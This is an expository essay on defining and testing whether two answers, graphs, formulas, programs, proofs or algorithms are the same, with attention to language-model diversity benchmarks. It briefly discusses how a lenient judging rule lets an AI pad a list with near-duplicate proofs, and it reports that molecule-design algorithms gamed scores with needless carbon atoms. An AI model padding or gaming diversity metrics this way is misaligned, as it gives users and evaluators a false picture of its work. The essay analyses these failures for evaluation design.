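Zhang and colleagues apply functional equivalence to every request in *NoveltyBench*. Two answers are functionally equivalent if someone who has seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. Differences in style, tone or length alone do not count, because they are of little use to the user. The argument for this standard is that it concerns what people want from a second answer and applies to requests that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

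The standard also lets Zhang and colleagues put a value on a whole series of answers. They imagine a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability *p*, which they set at 0.8. The value of *k* answers is

U = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ᵏ) × (*n*₁*u*₁ + *p* *n*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ᵏ⁻¹ *n*ₖ*u*ₖ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *n*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it is equivalent to an earlier one. Ten perfect answers score 10 if they are all different and 2.2 if they are all copies of the same answer, because then only the first adds to the score.

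Taken literally, the definition makes a worthless answer equivalent to anything the user has already seen, because it adds no benefit. In practice, Zhang and colleagues judge difference and quality separately, and their results show why both matter. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave an average of 6.74 different answers out of ten, compared with 2.88 for GPT-4o, but it scored lower for value, at 2.81 against 3.27.

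The second consequence is that benefit can depend on order. Someone who has read a detailed travel plan gains nothing from a one-line summary of it, but someone who has read only the summary may gain a lot from the plan. Because the relation is not symmetric, it cannot sort answers into classes unless someone decides how to treat such pairs.

A fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa applies the definition automatically. Zhang and colleagues themselves labelled the 1,100 pairs used to train and test it. This classifier did better than measures of word overlap and two fine-tuned OpenAI models.

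Besides the accuracy of 79% in its main text, the paper gives a figure of 71% in an appendix. Both come with an F1 score of 0.811, a measure that combines how many of the classifier's positive labels are right with how many of the true positives it finds:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors)

where TP is the number of true positives. With 100 test pairs, 79% accuracy means 21 errors, and 45 true positives then give 90/111, or 0.811. With 29 errors, no whole number of true positives gives 0.811 (62 gives 0.810 and 63 gives 0.813). If the paper computes F1 in the usual way, the 71% is therefore probably a slip. Even at 79%, the classifier gets about one pair in five wrong.

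### A standard for each type of task

Jain and colleagues object that a general standard doesn't specify which differences are meaningful, which varies from task to task. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same result, perhaps by different methods, but two riddles with the same solution may be disappointing. They therefore define eight types of task, each with its own standard.

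| Type of task | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | the correct answer given |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | the option chosen |
| Problem with one checkable solution | Count the divisors of 196 | the solution strategy |
| Problem or design task with many solutions | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | the solution strategy |
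| Encyclopedia question | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | the factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | creative elements such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | the view or perspective |

The first row strongly supports this approach. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that tries to vary its answer has to say something false. Jain and colleagues found that general requests for variety led models to give about two different answers to such questions.

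The two standards can also classify the same pair differently. Jain and colleagues include tone among the creative elements that a new piece of writing may vary, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a surface difference. A comic and a solemn version of one story would therefore be different under the first standard but probably the same under the second. An editor looking for a new plot would prefer the second standard, while an actor looking for audition pieces might prefer the first.

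So the type of task does not fully determine the purpose. Some requests also fit several types. Jain and colleagues note that practical guidance, for example, can be either a problem with many solutions or a request for advice. I think their table gives good defaults when the purpose is unknown, but a known purpose should override them.

### A general-purpose distance

The third approach is to compute the distance between embeddings, as Jiang and colleagues did. It takes little enough computation to use on very large collections, gives the same result each time, and does not require anyone to write a definition or identify the type of task.

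Goodman's objection applies here, though. An embedding model learns from its training data which differences increase the distance between two texts, but the person using the model has not chosen those differences and may not know what they are.

### Comparing the standards with human judgement

Jain and colleagues tested all three approaches against people's judgements of 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Half of the 22 annotators used a general standard, whether a user would likely see a meaningful difference, and the other half used the standard for the type of task. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement in order) between several automatic measures and the first group's majority vote.

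| Measure | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Language models told the task's standard | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 |
| Difference in vocabulary | 0.63 |
| *NoveltyBench* classifier | 0.60 |
| Difference measured by file compression | 0.28 |

This is good evidence that a capable model with a specific standard can reproduce people's judgements, but weaker evidence that the specific standard helps. The *NoveltyBench* classifier is a much smaller model than the three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4), and the comparison does not include those judges with only the general standard, so model size could explain some or all of the gap between 0.60 and 0.90.

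The majority votes of the two groups of annotators correlated at 0.90, so people who had never seen the eight types mostly drew the same distinctions as people who had. Jain and colleagues reasonably take this as support for their types, but it also means that people can apply a general standard like that of Zhang and colleagues quite well without further instructions. The more detailed instructions may be necessary mainly for software.

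Two features of the study favour the judges. Two of the three methods that produced the pairs used prompts based on the eight types, so many of the differences were probably the kinds the judges were told to look for. The judges also received the correct type for each request. When models had to identify the type themselves, the three larger ones matched the human label for 82% to 86% of requests, while two small open-weight models matched it for only 46% and 56%.

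The results for each type of request come from only 15 pairs. On creative writing, embedding distance scored 0.79, better than two of the three judges (0.67 and 0.74) and worse than the third (0.87). People also agreed with one another least on this type. On requests with several correct answers, all three judges matched the majority every time, while the *NoveltyBench* classifier scored 0.13. Embeddings may therefore be good enough for a first pass over stories, but short factual answers need a judge that compares only the facts.

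Jain and colleagues studied seven of the eight types. They left out problems with one checkable solution because the annotators lacked the mathematical training, so the study doesn't show whether people and models agree about when two mathematical strategies are the same.

### The cost of each mistake

A relation that is too fine lets padding through. If the teacher requires only six different strings, the list at the start of this section passes, although the pupils practise just three sums. A relation can also be too coarse and reject useful variants. If the teacher requires different approaches, E counts as a copy of A and is rejected, so the pupils lose their only practice in adding 5 and 2.

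Padding is easier to notice than a missing variant, because readers can see the extra copies and delete them. This makes it tempting to choose a relation that is too coarse, one that rejects variants by treating different answers as the same.

When it is unclear whether a new item is a copy, the choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the item is a copy for the purpose at hand, *C* the cost of keeping a copy, and *L* the cost of losing a useful variant. Keeping the item has an expected cost of *qC* and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, so it is better to keep the item if

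*q* < *L* / (*C* + *L*)

A redundant software test may take a fraction of a second to run, while leaving out a distinct one may let a fault through. If losing a distinct test is nine times as bad as keeping a copy, a tester should keep any test that is less than 90% likely to be a copy. For a company that will build a prototype of every idea on the list, keeping a copy may be worse than losing a distinct idea. If it is nine times as bad, the company should drop any idea with more than a 10% chance of being a copy.

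## How can sameness be tested exactly for graphs, formulas and programs?

For some kinds of item, a procedure can determine exactly whether one is a copy of another, so nobody has to estimate the probability. Graphs are the clearest case. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them, like towns and the roads between them. Two graphs are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of the points turns one graph, including its edges, into the other.

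The position of the points on the page doesn't affect whether two graphs are the same. Suppose points 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the corners of a square, in that order. The edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 form its outline, and the edges 1–3, 3–2, 2–4 and 4–1 form a bow tie. Swapping the names 2 and 3 turns the first list of edges into the second, so the two drawings show the same graph up to isomorphism.

Four points form six pairs, and each pair either has an edge or does not. That makes 2⁶ = 64 graphs if the names of the points matter, but only 11 up to isomorphism. The table lists each of the 11 classes with its degrees (the number of edges at each point) and how many of the 64 graphs belong to it.

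| Edges | Graph | Degrees | Labelled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | four separate points | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | one edge | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 2 | two edges that share a point | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 12 |
| 2 | two separate edges | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | triangle and a separate point | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | star (one point joined to the other three) | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | path through all four points | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 12 |
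| 4 | square | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| 4 | triangle with one edge attached | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 12 |
| 5 | every edge but one | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 6 |
| 6 | every edge | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |

### Searching for a renaming

The most direct test is to try renaming the points of one graph until it matches the other. Four points have 4! = 24 renamings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If the graphs are isomorphic, the search may end early, as McKay and Piperno (2013) point out in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*. If they are not, the search has to rule out every renaming.

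McKay and Piperno also consider direct comparison a poor way to remove copies from a large collection. It works on two graphs at a time, and 1,000 graphs form 499,500 pairs.

### Invariants

An invariant is a property that equivalent items always share. The number of edges in a graph is an invariant because renaming points cannot change it, so a graph with three edges is never isomorphic to one with four. Two graphs with the same number of edges can still be different. The star and the path both have three edges, but the star has a point of degree 3 and the path does not. The list of degrees is also an invariant, so these two graphs are not isomorphic.

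All 11 graphs in the table have different lists of degrees, so for graphs on four points the list is enough to tell whether two graphs are the same. It is not enough on five points, where a path through all five and a triangle with a separate edge both have degrees 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. An invariant can therefore prove two items different, but a match does not prove them the same unless someone has shown that the invariant has a different value for every class.

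Invariants are still useful for counting. If ten graphs have six different lists of degrees, at least six of them are different up to isomorphism. The number of different strings gives an upper limit, and if the two limits agree, the count is exact.

### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a standard representative of each class. McKay and Piperno define it as a function C such that C(G) is isomorphic to G, and C gives the same result for every renamed version of G. Isomorphic graphs therefore have the same canonical form. Conversely, if C(G) = C(H), then G and H are both isomorphic to that graph, and so to each other.

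A graph can be written as a code by listing the pairs of points in a fixed order, here 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, and writing 1 for a pair with an edge and 0 for a pair without one. The outline of the square becomes 101101 and the bow tie 011110. One simple canonical form is the largest code among all 24 renamings of the points. It is 110011 for both drawings, 110010 for the path and 111000 for the star.

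Software then has to process each graph only once. Given 1,000 graphs, it can sort their codes and keep one graph for each different code, without comparing the graphs in pairs. However, computing the codes is difficult. Hartke and Radcliffe write in *McKay’s Canonical Graph Labeling Algorithm* that finding the largest code typically means checking essentially every renaming.

### How nauty and Traces avoid most renamings

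Two widely used programs, Brendan McKay's nauty and Adolfo Piperno's Traces, compute a canonical form from far fewer renamings. Hartke and Radcliffe explain the method with a graph of nine points arranged like the keys 1 to 9 on a telephone, with an edge between keys directly beside or above each other.

1. Group the points by degree. The corners (1, 3, 7, 9) have degree 2, the sides (2, 4, 6, 8) degree 3 and the centre (5) degree 4. If points in one group have different numbers of neighbours in some other group, split their group, and repeat until nothing changes. Here the three groups are already stable.
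2. Single out one point from a group that still has several members, and refine the groups again. Singling out 1 separates its neighbours 2 and 4 from 6 and 8. It also separates corner 9, which has no edge to 2 or 4, from corners 3 and 7. Singling out 3 then puts every point in a group of its own, and the order of the groups gives each point its new number.
3. Go back and try the other choices in step 2. Of all the renumbered graphs, keep the one with the largest code.

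The program can start from any of four corners and then has two options, which makes 8 renumberings instead of 9! = 362,880. In this example all eight produce the same graph, because the grid looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection. When two renumberings produce the same graph, the program has found a symmetry, which it can use to skip choices that would only repeat earlier work.

A program that tests whether two graphs are the same cannot skip choices merely because refinement leaves the points in one group. *Practical Graph Isomorphism*, a page on the nauty and Traces website, shows a graph in which refinement leaves points 3, 4, 5 and 6 in one group, although no symmetry takes 3 or 4 to 5 or 6.

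Grouping by degree does not help if every point has the same degree. Six points can form a hexagon or two separate triangles, and in both graphs every point has degree 2. Counting the triangles at each point distinguishes these two graphs, and nauty has a small library of such stronger invariants for difficult graphs. Hartke and Radcliffe note that McKay's algorithm usually performs very well but takes exponential time on some inputs. In 2019 László Babai announced a method with a much better upper limit on running time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

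A list of graphs from a language model is unlikely to run into these limits. In McKay and Piperno's tests, Traces was the fastest program on most of the difficult graph families, but they preferred nauty for checking large numbers of small graphs. Someone who only needs small graphs that are all different may not need a language model. The package McKay and Piperno describe in *nauty and Traces* includes geng, which generates non-isomorphic graphs very quickly.

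Chemists have the same problem with molecules, whose atoms and bonds form a graph. SMILES, a common notation, writes a molecule as a string, but one molecule can have several spellings, such as CCO and OCC for ethanol. *Llamol* (2024), which presents a molecule-design model, measures novelty by comparing new molecules' strings with those in a reference dataset. The paper acknowledges that this misses alternative spellings, so a known molecule in a new spelling would count as novel. Converting every string to a canonical spelling first would avoid the error.

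### Formulas

A polynomial in one variable can be put into canonical form by multiplying out the brackets, collecting like terms and writing the highest power first. This turns 4 + 2x, 2(x + 2) and x + x + 4 into 2x + 4.

A formula's value at a chosen number is an invariant. At x = 1, both 2x + 4 and 5x + 1 equal 6, which doesn't show whether they are the same, but at x = 2 they equal 8 and 11, so they are different. Two different polynomials of degree (highest power) at most *d* can agree at no more than *d* numbers, so two that agree at *d* + 1 numbers must be the same. For example, x² and 3x − 2 agree at 1 and 2 but not at 3.

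Logical formulas can also be tested exactly, by comparing their values for every combination of true and false. "Not (p and q)" and "(not p) or (not q)" agree in all four cases. But the number of cases doubles with each added variable and exceeds a billion with 30 variables.

Two formulas that differ only in their variable names, such as 2x + 4 and 2y + 4, describe the same rule if the letters are only placeholders. If x stands for a price and y for a weight, they describe different rules, and so do x + 2y and y + 2x. A renaming must also be one-to-one, because replacing y with x in x + y gives 2x, which is a different formula.

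Checking whether two formulas are the same when variable names and order are both ignored can be as hard as checking whether two graphs are isomorphic. If each variable stands for a point and each product for an edge, the four-point path becomes ab + bc + cd and the star becomes ab + ac + ad. Two such sums are the same up to renaming and reordering exactly when their graphs are isomorphic. Short formulas can be checked without special software, since three variables have only six possible renamings.

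### Why programs have no general test

Two programs behave alike if they give the same output for every input. Copies that differ only in spacing and variable names are easy to detect without considering behaviour, because numbering the variables in order of first appearance and standardising the layout makes their text identical. Programs written in different ways must be compared by behaviour, and no procedure can do this for all programs.

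The proof relies on a result of Alan Turing's from 1936, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. Take any program P and input w, and write two new programs:

- A ignores its own input, runs P on w without showing any output, and then prints 0.
- B ignores its own input and prints 0.

A and B behave alike if P stops on w, but differ if P runs forever, because A then never prints anything. A procedure that could always determine whether two programs behave alike would therefore determine whether P stops on w, which Turing showed is impossible to do in general. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

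The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove whether particular programs are the same. If two programs always stop and accept only a finite set of inputs, running both on every input and comparing the outputs proves whether they behave the same. For the triangle program with whole-number sides from 1 to 100, that takes a million runs of each program.

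### Comparing outputs on chosen inputs

The usual substitute for an exact test is to run the programs on a finite set of inputs and treat them as the same if all their outputs match. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use this test to infer a user's intended program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They group candidate programs by their outputs on a random sample of inputs, then ask the user for the correct outputs for the sampled inputs that best separate the remaining groups.

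Having the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs is an equivalence relation, so it sorts programs into a definite number of groups. The list of outputs is an invariant but not a canonical form. One different output proves that two programs differ, but programs whose outputs all match may still differ on other inputs. The faulty triangle program described at the start, for example, matches a correct one on all ten inputs listed there. Adding inputs can split groups but never merge them, so the number of "different" programs depends partly on how many inputs the tester tries.

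Some programs never stop, so a test that runs them needs a time limit. Chan and Cotterell treat running out of time as an output of its own. The test can therefore count two programs as different when they would give the same answer but only one finishes in time.

They also give a limit on how wrong a matching program can be. Let *N* be the number of random inputs, *p*(*f*) the probability assigned to program *f* before seeing any outputs, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program *f* that matches the target on all *N* inputs satisfies

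error(*f*) ≤ [ln(1/*p*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ)] / *N*

where the error is the share of inputs, drawn in the same way as the sample, on which *f* and the target differ. The reason is that a program with error ε matches on *N* random inputs with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−ε*N*). If the error of *f* exceeds the limit, this probability is below δ*p*(*f*), and adding these up over all programs gives at most δ.

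For a program with a prior probability of one in a million, 1,000 matching inputs and a 5% risk, the limit on the disagreement rate is 1.7%. That may be too weak if the exceptions matter. For example, if two calendar programs differ only on 29 February, which is one day in 1,461, a sample of 1,000 random dates has about a 50% chance of missing the difference. A tester who suspects such a case should include it deliberately.

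Another option is to have a language model read both programs and judge whether they are equivalent. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way. The best, o4-mini, was right on 91% of pairs in a set built by renaming variables, but on only 82% in a set of programs that people had written independently. In a separate test with three runs per pair, o4-mini's answer changed between runs for 18% of 900 pairs. The smaller models were often useless. Mistral-7B called nearly every pair equivalent, and scored 51% on each of the first two sets because half the pairs in each were equivalent.

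These results give no reason to use a model where an exact procedure exists, as it does for renamed variables. For independently written programs, a model's verdict can help find suspicious pairs, but an input on which the outputs differ is much better evidence. o4-mini is an older model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the expected verdict on 19 of 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong.

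Sun and colleagues labeled two contest programs as equivalent if both had passed all the contest's test cases. When they examined 72 apparent model errors by hand, they found that 17 were problems with the labels, which shows the limits of finite testing.

### Copies that pass an exact test

An exact test can also treat examples as different when the difference does not matter. For example, it is false that the points of every triangle-free graph can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins points of the same colour. A pentagon is a counterexample, because alternating colours around its five points leaves two neighbours with the same colour. Adding one or two isolated points (points without edges) to the pentagon gives two more counterexamples. Someone who has seen the pentagon learns nothing from the other two, but no two of the three graphs are isomorphic, because they have different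 numbers of points.

A trivially extended copy is formally different from the original but adds nothing useful. For example, a = 1 and b = 1 refute the claim that (a + b)² = a² + b², and multiplying both numbers by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives unlimited further counterexamples. Similarly, if a few lines of unused code are added to a program, the two versions still differ after names and layout are standardised. Comparing behaviour would treat the two versions as the same, unless the added code also prints a greeting for one input that never occurs in practice.

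In chemistry, algorithms have exploited this weakness. *Molecule auto-correction to facilitate molecular design* (2024) notes earlier reports of algorithms that made their output look more diverse or raised their scores by adding needless carbon atoms to molecules. The paper's own search method sometimes grew long carbon chains because its score rewarded familiar chemical features. A different score prevented the chains, but the search still occasionally inserted extra carbons between other atoms.

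One remedy is to ask for minimal examples, which stop being examples if any part is removed. The extended pentagon is not minimal, because it is still a counterexample without its isolated point. Removing any point from the pentagon itself leaves a path, which needs only two colours, so the pentagon is minimal. A heptagon is also minimal, and it is a new counterexample because it does not contain the pentagon. The request should say "minimal" rather than "smallest", because "smallest" would exclude the heptagon and leave the pentagon as the only answer.

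The alternative is to widen the relation so that it ignores trivial extensions. A safe way is to define a procedure that strips them off, and to count two items as the same if their stripped versions are the same. This gives an equivalence relation whenever the comparison of stripped versions is one. For graphs, the procedure deletes isolated points and then computes a canonical form. There are 18 graphs with one to four points up to isomorphism, but 11 if isolated points are ignored. For whole-number counterexamples that remain valid when scaled, the procedure divides the numbers by their greatest common factor, which turns (6,8) into (3,4).

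Stripping removes only the extensions that someone thought to list. For example, deleting isolated points leaves a pentagon with a separate square beside it unchanged, but asking for minimal counterexamples excludes it. Neither method always works for programs, because no procedure can find all unused code. If a program must finish running P on input w before it reaches a certain line, that line is unused exactly when P never stops on w, and no procedure can determine this in every case.

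Whether an extension is trivial also depends on the purpose. An isolated point adds nothing to a counterexample about colouring, but it is a useful test for a program that counts the separate pieces of a graph, because a faulty program might find pieces by following edges and miss any point without them.

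## When are two proofs, algorithms or solutions different?

If someone asks for five different sorting algorithms, comparing their outputs won't show whether they differ, because every correct one gives the same output. The same applies to three proofs of one theorem or another way to solve an equation. Such answers can differ only in how they reach the result.

Take the theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². Chris Sangwin found twenty "remarkably different" ways to prove it, according to Stephenson (2023), in *On 'Sums of the first n integers'*. Here are four proofs:

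- Induction: The formula holds for *n* = 1. If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², adding the next one, 2*k* + 1, gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)², so the formula holds for every *n*. NRICH, a mathematics website for schools, has a pupil's version of this proof.
- Telescoping: Each odd number is the difference between two neighbouring squares, 2*k* − 1 = *k*² − (*k* − 1)². The sum is therefore (1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (*n*² − (*n* − 1)²), in which everything cancels except *n*².
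- Pairing: Write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath, as Thompson (2016), in *What's Possible*, does. Each of the *n* columns adds up to 2*n*, so two copies of the sum make 2*n*² and one makes *n*².
- Nested squares: Start with one dot. An L-shaped strip of 3 dots turns it into a 2-by-2 square, a strip of 5 turns that into a 3-by-3 square, and so on up to *n* by *n*.

These are four proofs if each named technique counts once. But the induction step relies on (*k* + 1)² − *k*² = 2*k* + 1, which is the telescoping identity with *k* + 1 in place of *k*. The picture shows the same identity, since the strip that enlarges a square from side *k* − 1 to side *k* has 2*k* − 1 dots. Only pairing relies on a different key step, so there are two proofs if we count by key step.

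Induction and telescoping coincide for other sums too. To prove by induction that *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ equals *f*(*n*), one checks that *f*(1) = *a*₁ and that *f*(*k*) − *f*(*k* − 1) = *a*ₖ for every later *k*. A telescoping proof needs the same two facts.

We can also compare proofs by what else they can prove. Pairing works for any list of numbers with equal gaps, such as 1 + 4 + 7 + 10, but not for the cubes 1 + 8 + 27, because 1 + 27 does not equal 8 + 8. Induction and telescoping work for both kinds of sum.

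A teacher who wants pupils to practise techniques has good reason to count induction and telescoping as two proofs, but someone looking for a new explanation of why the formula holds would count them as one, because both give the same explanation. Counting proofs by explanation would be possible if one could identify the main ideas of a proof. Sangwin and Tanswell (2023) consider this "appealing conjecture" in *Developing new picture proofs that the sums of the first n odd integers are squares*.

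Experts may also disagree about whether a change of notation makes a proof different. According to *This proof which is not one* (2025), mathematicians tend to see an ancient Greek geometric proof rewritten in algebra as essentially the same proof, while historians tend to see it as different. Replacing the nested squares with the telescoping sum is a small change of this kind.

### Can one relation capture "the same algorithm"?

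The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) give three arguments that no such relation exists.

Competent people disagree about when two algorithms are different. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 21 and 6, the usual version divides 21 by 6, which leaves 3, and then 6 by 3, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until both are equal, so 21 becomes 15, 9 and 3, and then 6 becomes 3. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who cannot yet divide can use it, but most mathematicians would probably call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

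The answer also depends on the purpose. Suppose one program needs the output of another. It can store the whole output, which takes more memory, or rerun the other program whenever it needs the next character, which takes more time. A programmer with plenty of memory and time may see the choice as an implementation detail, but for one with a strict memory limit the two methods are different algorithms.

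Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be transitive. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the piles in pairs. With 32 papers, this is a pure mergesort if each pile has one paper and a pure insertion sort if there is a single pile. Going from piles of 4 to piles of 8 hardly seems to change the algorithm, but five such doublings turn mergesort into insertion sort.

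The best reply is that a request for different algorithms does not need a relation that matches everyone's intuition. Someone can stipulate that two sorting programs are the same if both merge sorted piles or neither does, which gives an equivalence relation with two classes. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but this matters only if the list contains borderline cases. Blass and colleagues allow for such rules, since they expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to suit a more or less specific purpose.

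Some researchers have proposed general definitions anyway. Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that two programs express the same algorithm if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same next state after each. Blass and colleagues object that this definition counts the two versions of Euclid's algorithm as different, and even programs that differ only in their variable names. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) instead defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps. This definition is precise, but someone still has to decide how much detail a step includes. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm have different traces if a division counts as one step, but they may have the same traces if the trace breaks each division down into subtractions.

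A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), uses a metric, a measure of distance. Distances suit gradual changes, such as the change in pile size, but counting different algorithms would still require a cut-off.

### When are two proofs essentially the same?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked when two proofs are different. According to *Descending proofs into algorithms* (2016), he has discussed the irrationality of √2, for which the website Cut the Knot lists 28 proofs. All of them seem to rely on a contradiction or on infinite descent, which means showing that any solution leads to a smaller one, and so on forever.

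Two proofs by descent that √2 is irrational could be counted as one proof or two. Both start by supposing that √2 = *p*/*q* for positive whole numbers *p* and *q*, so that *p*² = 2*q*². In the first, *p* must be even, which makes *q* even too, and halving both gives a fraction with smaller numbers. In the second, (2*q* − *p*)/(*p* − *q*) also equals √2 and has a smaller denominator. Either step could be repeated forever, but positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. The proofs have the same outline, but only the first uses even numbers.

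In an online discussion that Roberts (2011) started, the philosopher David Corfield remarks that people can clearly judge whether a new proof is a minor variant or radically new, although there seem to be no tools to formalise this judgement. He favours the "conceptual" approach that Terence Tao suggested in a comment on Gowers's post. Another participant objects that Tao's suggestion relies on a proof's outline, when the hardest and newest part is often in the details. Vladimir Voevodsky's work on motives, for example, followed an analogy that others had tried decades earlier without success. By that argument, the two proofs about √2 are different because they use different steps to reach a smaller fraction.

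*Only one proof*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, also doubts that reducing proofs to their essence is a robust way to classify them. The differences between two arguments presumably seem less significant to a reader with a more powerful intellect. The message answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether two computer-assisted proofs of the four-colour theorem are essentially the same, since both rely on the same crucial idea.

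### Removing detours from a proof

Logicians have proposed more exact criteria for formal derivations, in which every step applies a fixed rule. Došen surveys two of them in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*. Dag Prawitz proposed that two derivations represent the same proof if and only if they are equivalent under the steps that reduce a derivation to normal form. These steps mainly remove detours. For example, someone who has proved A and B separately might combine them into "A and B" and then infer A from that. Removing the detour leaves the original proof of A.

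This is an equivalence relation by construction. The same relation also arises in the lambda calculus, a formal language for functions, and in category theory, where mathematicians first studied it for other reasons. Došen counts this in the proposal's favour.

Removing a detour also explains much of the similarity between telescoping and induction. Telescoping uses the general rule that the differences *f*(*k*) − *f*(*k* − 1), for *k* from 1 to *n*, add up to *f*(*n*) − *f*(0). A formal proof would prove this rule by induction and then apply it to *f*(*k*) = *k*². Proving a general rule only to use one case of it is a detour, and removing the detour leaves an induction about squares. This is nearly the ordinary induction proof, but it uses the identity for 2*k* − 1 at a different point.

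Joachim Lambek suggested another criterion, based on how far a derivation can be generalised. From "p and p" one can infer p by taking either the first p or the second. If the second p is replaced with q, the first derivation gives p and the second gives q, so Lambek counts them as different proofs. His criterion and Prawitz's agree only for limited parts of logic, and Prawitz's has not worked well for classical logic, the logic most mathematicians use.

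The main objection to such criteria is that they count too many proofs as different. Blass and colleagues point out that mathematicians still consider a proof the same after much larger rearrangements than these criteria allow. A list of proofs could therefore pass a test based on normal forms and still contain several versions of one argument. Few solutions from a language model are formal derivations, so someone would also have to formalise most of them before applying the test.

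### How AI studies define a new solution

Researchers who test language models have relied on written criteria instead. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, introduced CreativeMath, a benchmark of competition problems with solutions that people had posted online. They showed a model a problem and one to five of its solutions, and asked for a new one. In consultation with several mathematicians, they agreed on five differences that make solutions distinct:

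1. The methods are fundamentally different, such as algebra and geometry.
2. The intermediate steps differ significantly.
3. The solutions rely on different assumptions or conditions.
4. One solution applies to a broader class of problems.
5. One solution is notably simpler or more complex.

Two solutions count as the same only if they agree in all five respects, which makes the standard fairly fine-grained. The fifth criterion can make sameness non-transitive, because several small simplifications can add up to a notable one.

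GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as judges. All three had to accept a solution as correct before a majority vote decided whether it was new. Ye and colleagues first removed any passages in which the model explained why its solution was different, to avoid influencing the judges. To assess correctness, they asked the judges only whether the solution led to the same result as the known ones. That is a weak test for proofs, because the problem usually states the result, and a faulty argument can still reach it.

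In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed similar judgements for a training method called DARLING. Their prompt for judging whether two solutions use different strategies lists three kinds of difference: different methods, significant differences in key reasoning steps or assumptions, and different underlying concepts. Two solutions with the same general approach also count as different under the prompt if they "differ meaningfully" in intermediate steps crucial to the solution.

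The table applies four standards to the proofs about odd numbers. Pairing is separate from the other three under all of them.

| Standard | Induction and telescoping | Telescoping and nested squares | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technique | different | different | 4 |
| Key step | same | same | 2 |
| Ye and colleagues | probably different | different | probably 4 |
| Li and colleagues | unclear | different | 3 or 4 |

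Both studies give algebra versus geometry as an example of different methods, so both standards count the picture and the telescoping sum as different, even though the two share an identity. Induction and telescoping are harder to classify. Assuming the formula for *k* is quite different from cancelling a row of squares, so these two proofs probably meet the second criterion of Ye and colleagues. Under the prompt of Li and colleagues, a judge could call the strategies the same if the shared identity seems the crucial step, but would call them different if the induction assumption does.

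The rule about intermediate steps also lets an AI pad its list with very similar proofs. Once the formula is checked for *n* = 1 and *n* = 2, induction can go from *k* to *k* + 2 by adding two odd numbers at once, since *k*² + (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 3) = (*k* + 2)². Steps of three, four or any other size also work. Each version changes the central calculation, so a lenient judge could accept any number of them as different. Counting by named technique would treat them all as one proof. Jain and colleagues ask for different solution strategies to mathematics problems, but that wording doesn't settle whether these versions count as different.

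### Do experts agree?

No published study seems to measure how often mathematicians agree that two correct solutions are different. The consultation for CreativeMath produced criteria, but agreeing on criteria is easier than agreeing on how to apply them to a particular pair. In DARLING, a classifier for mathematical solutions reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples, but the labels came from another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The figure therefore measures how well one model reproduces another's labels, and people might disagree with both models.

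For other kinds of answers, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the human labels from *NoveltyBench*. These classifiers matched people's judgments better than GPT-4o and o1-mini did when prompted to judge. This is some reason to want human labels for mathematics too, although the task was different and both models are now old.

Researchers have studied how experts judge whether a proof is valid, but the results are disputed. Matthew Inglis and colleagues concluded from one study that there is probably no objective standard of what constitutes a proof. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argues that the data do not support this conclusion. Even if two mathematicians agree that both proofs about √2 are valid, they can still disagree about whether the proofs are the same.

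## When do two test cases test different things?

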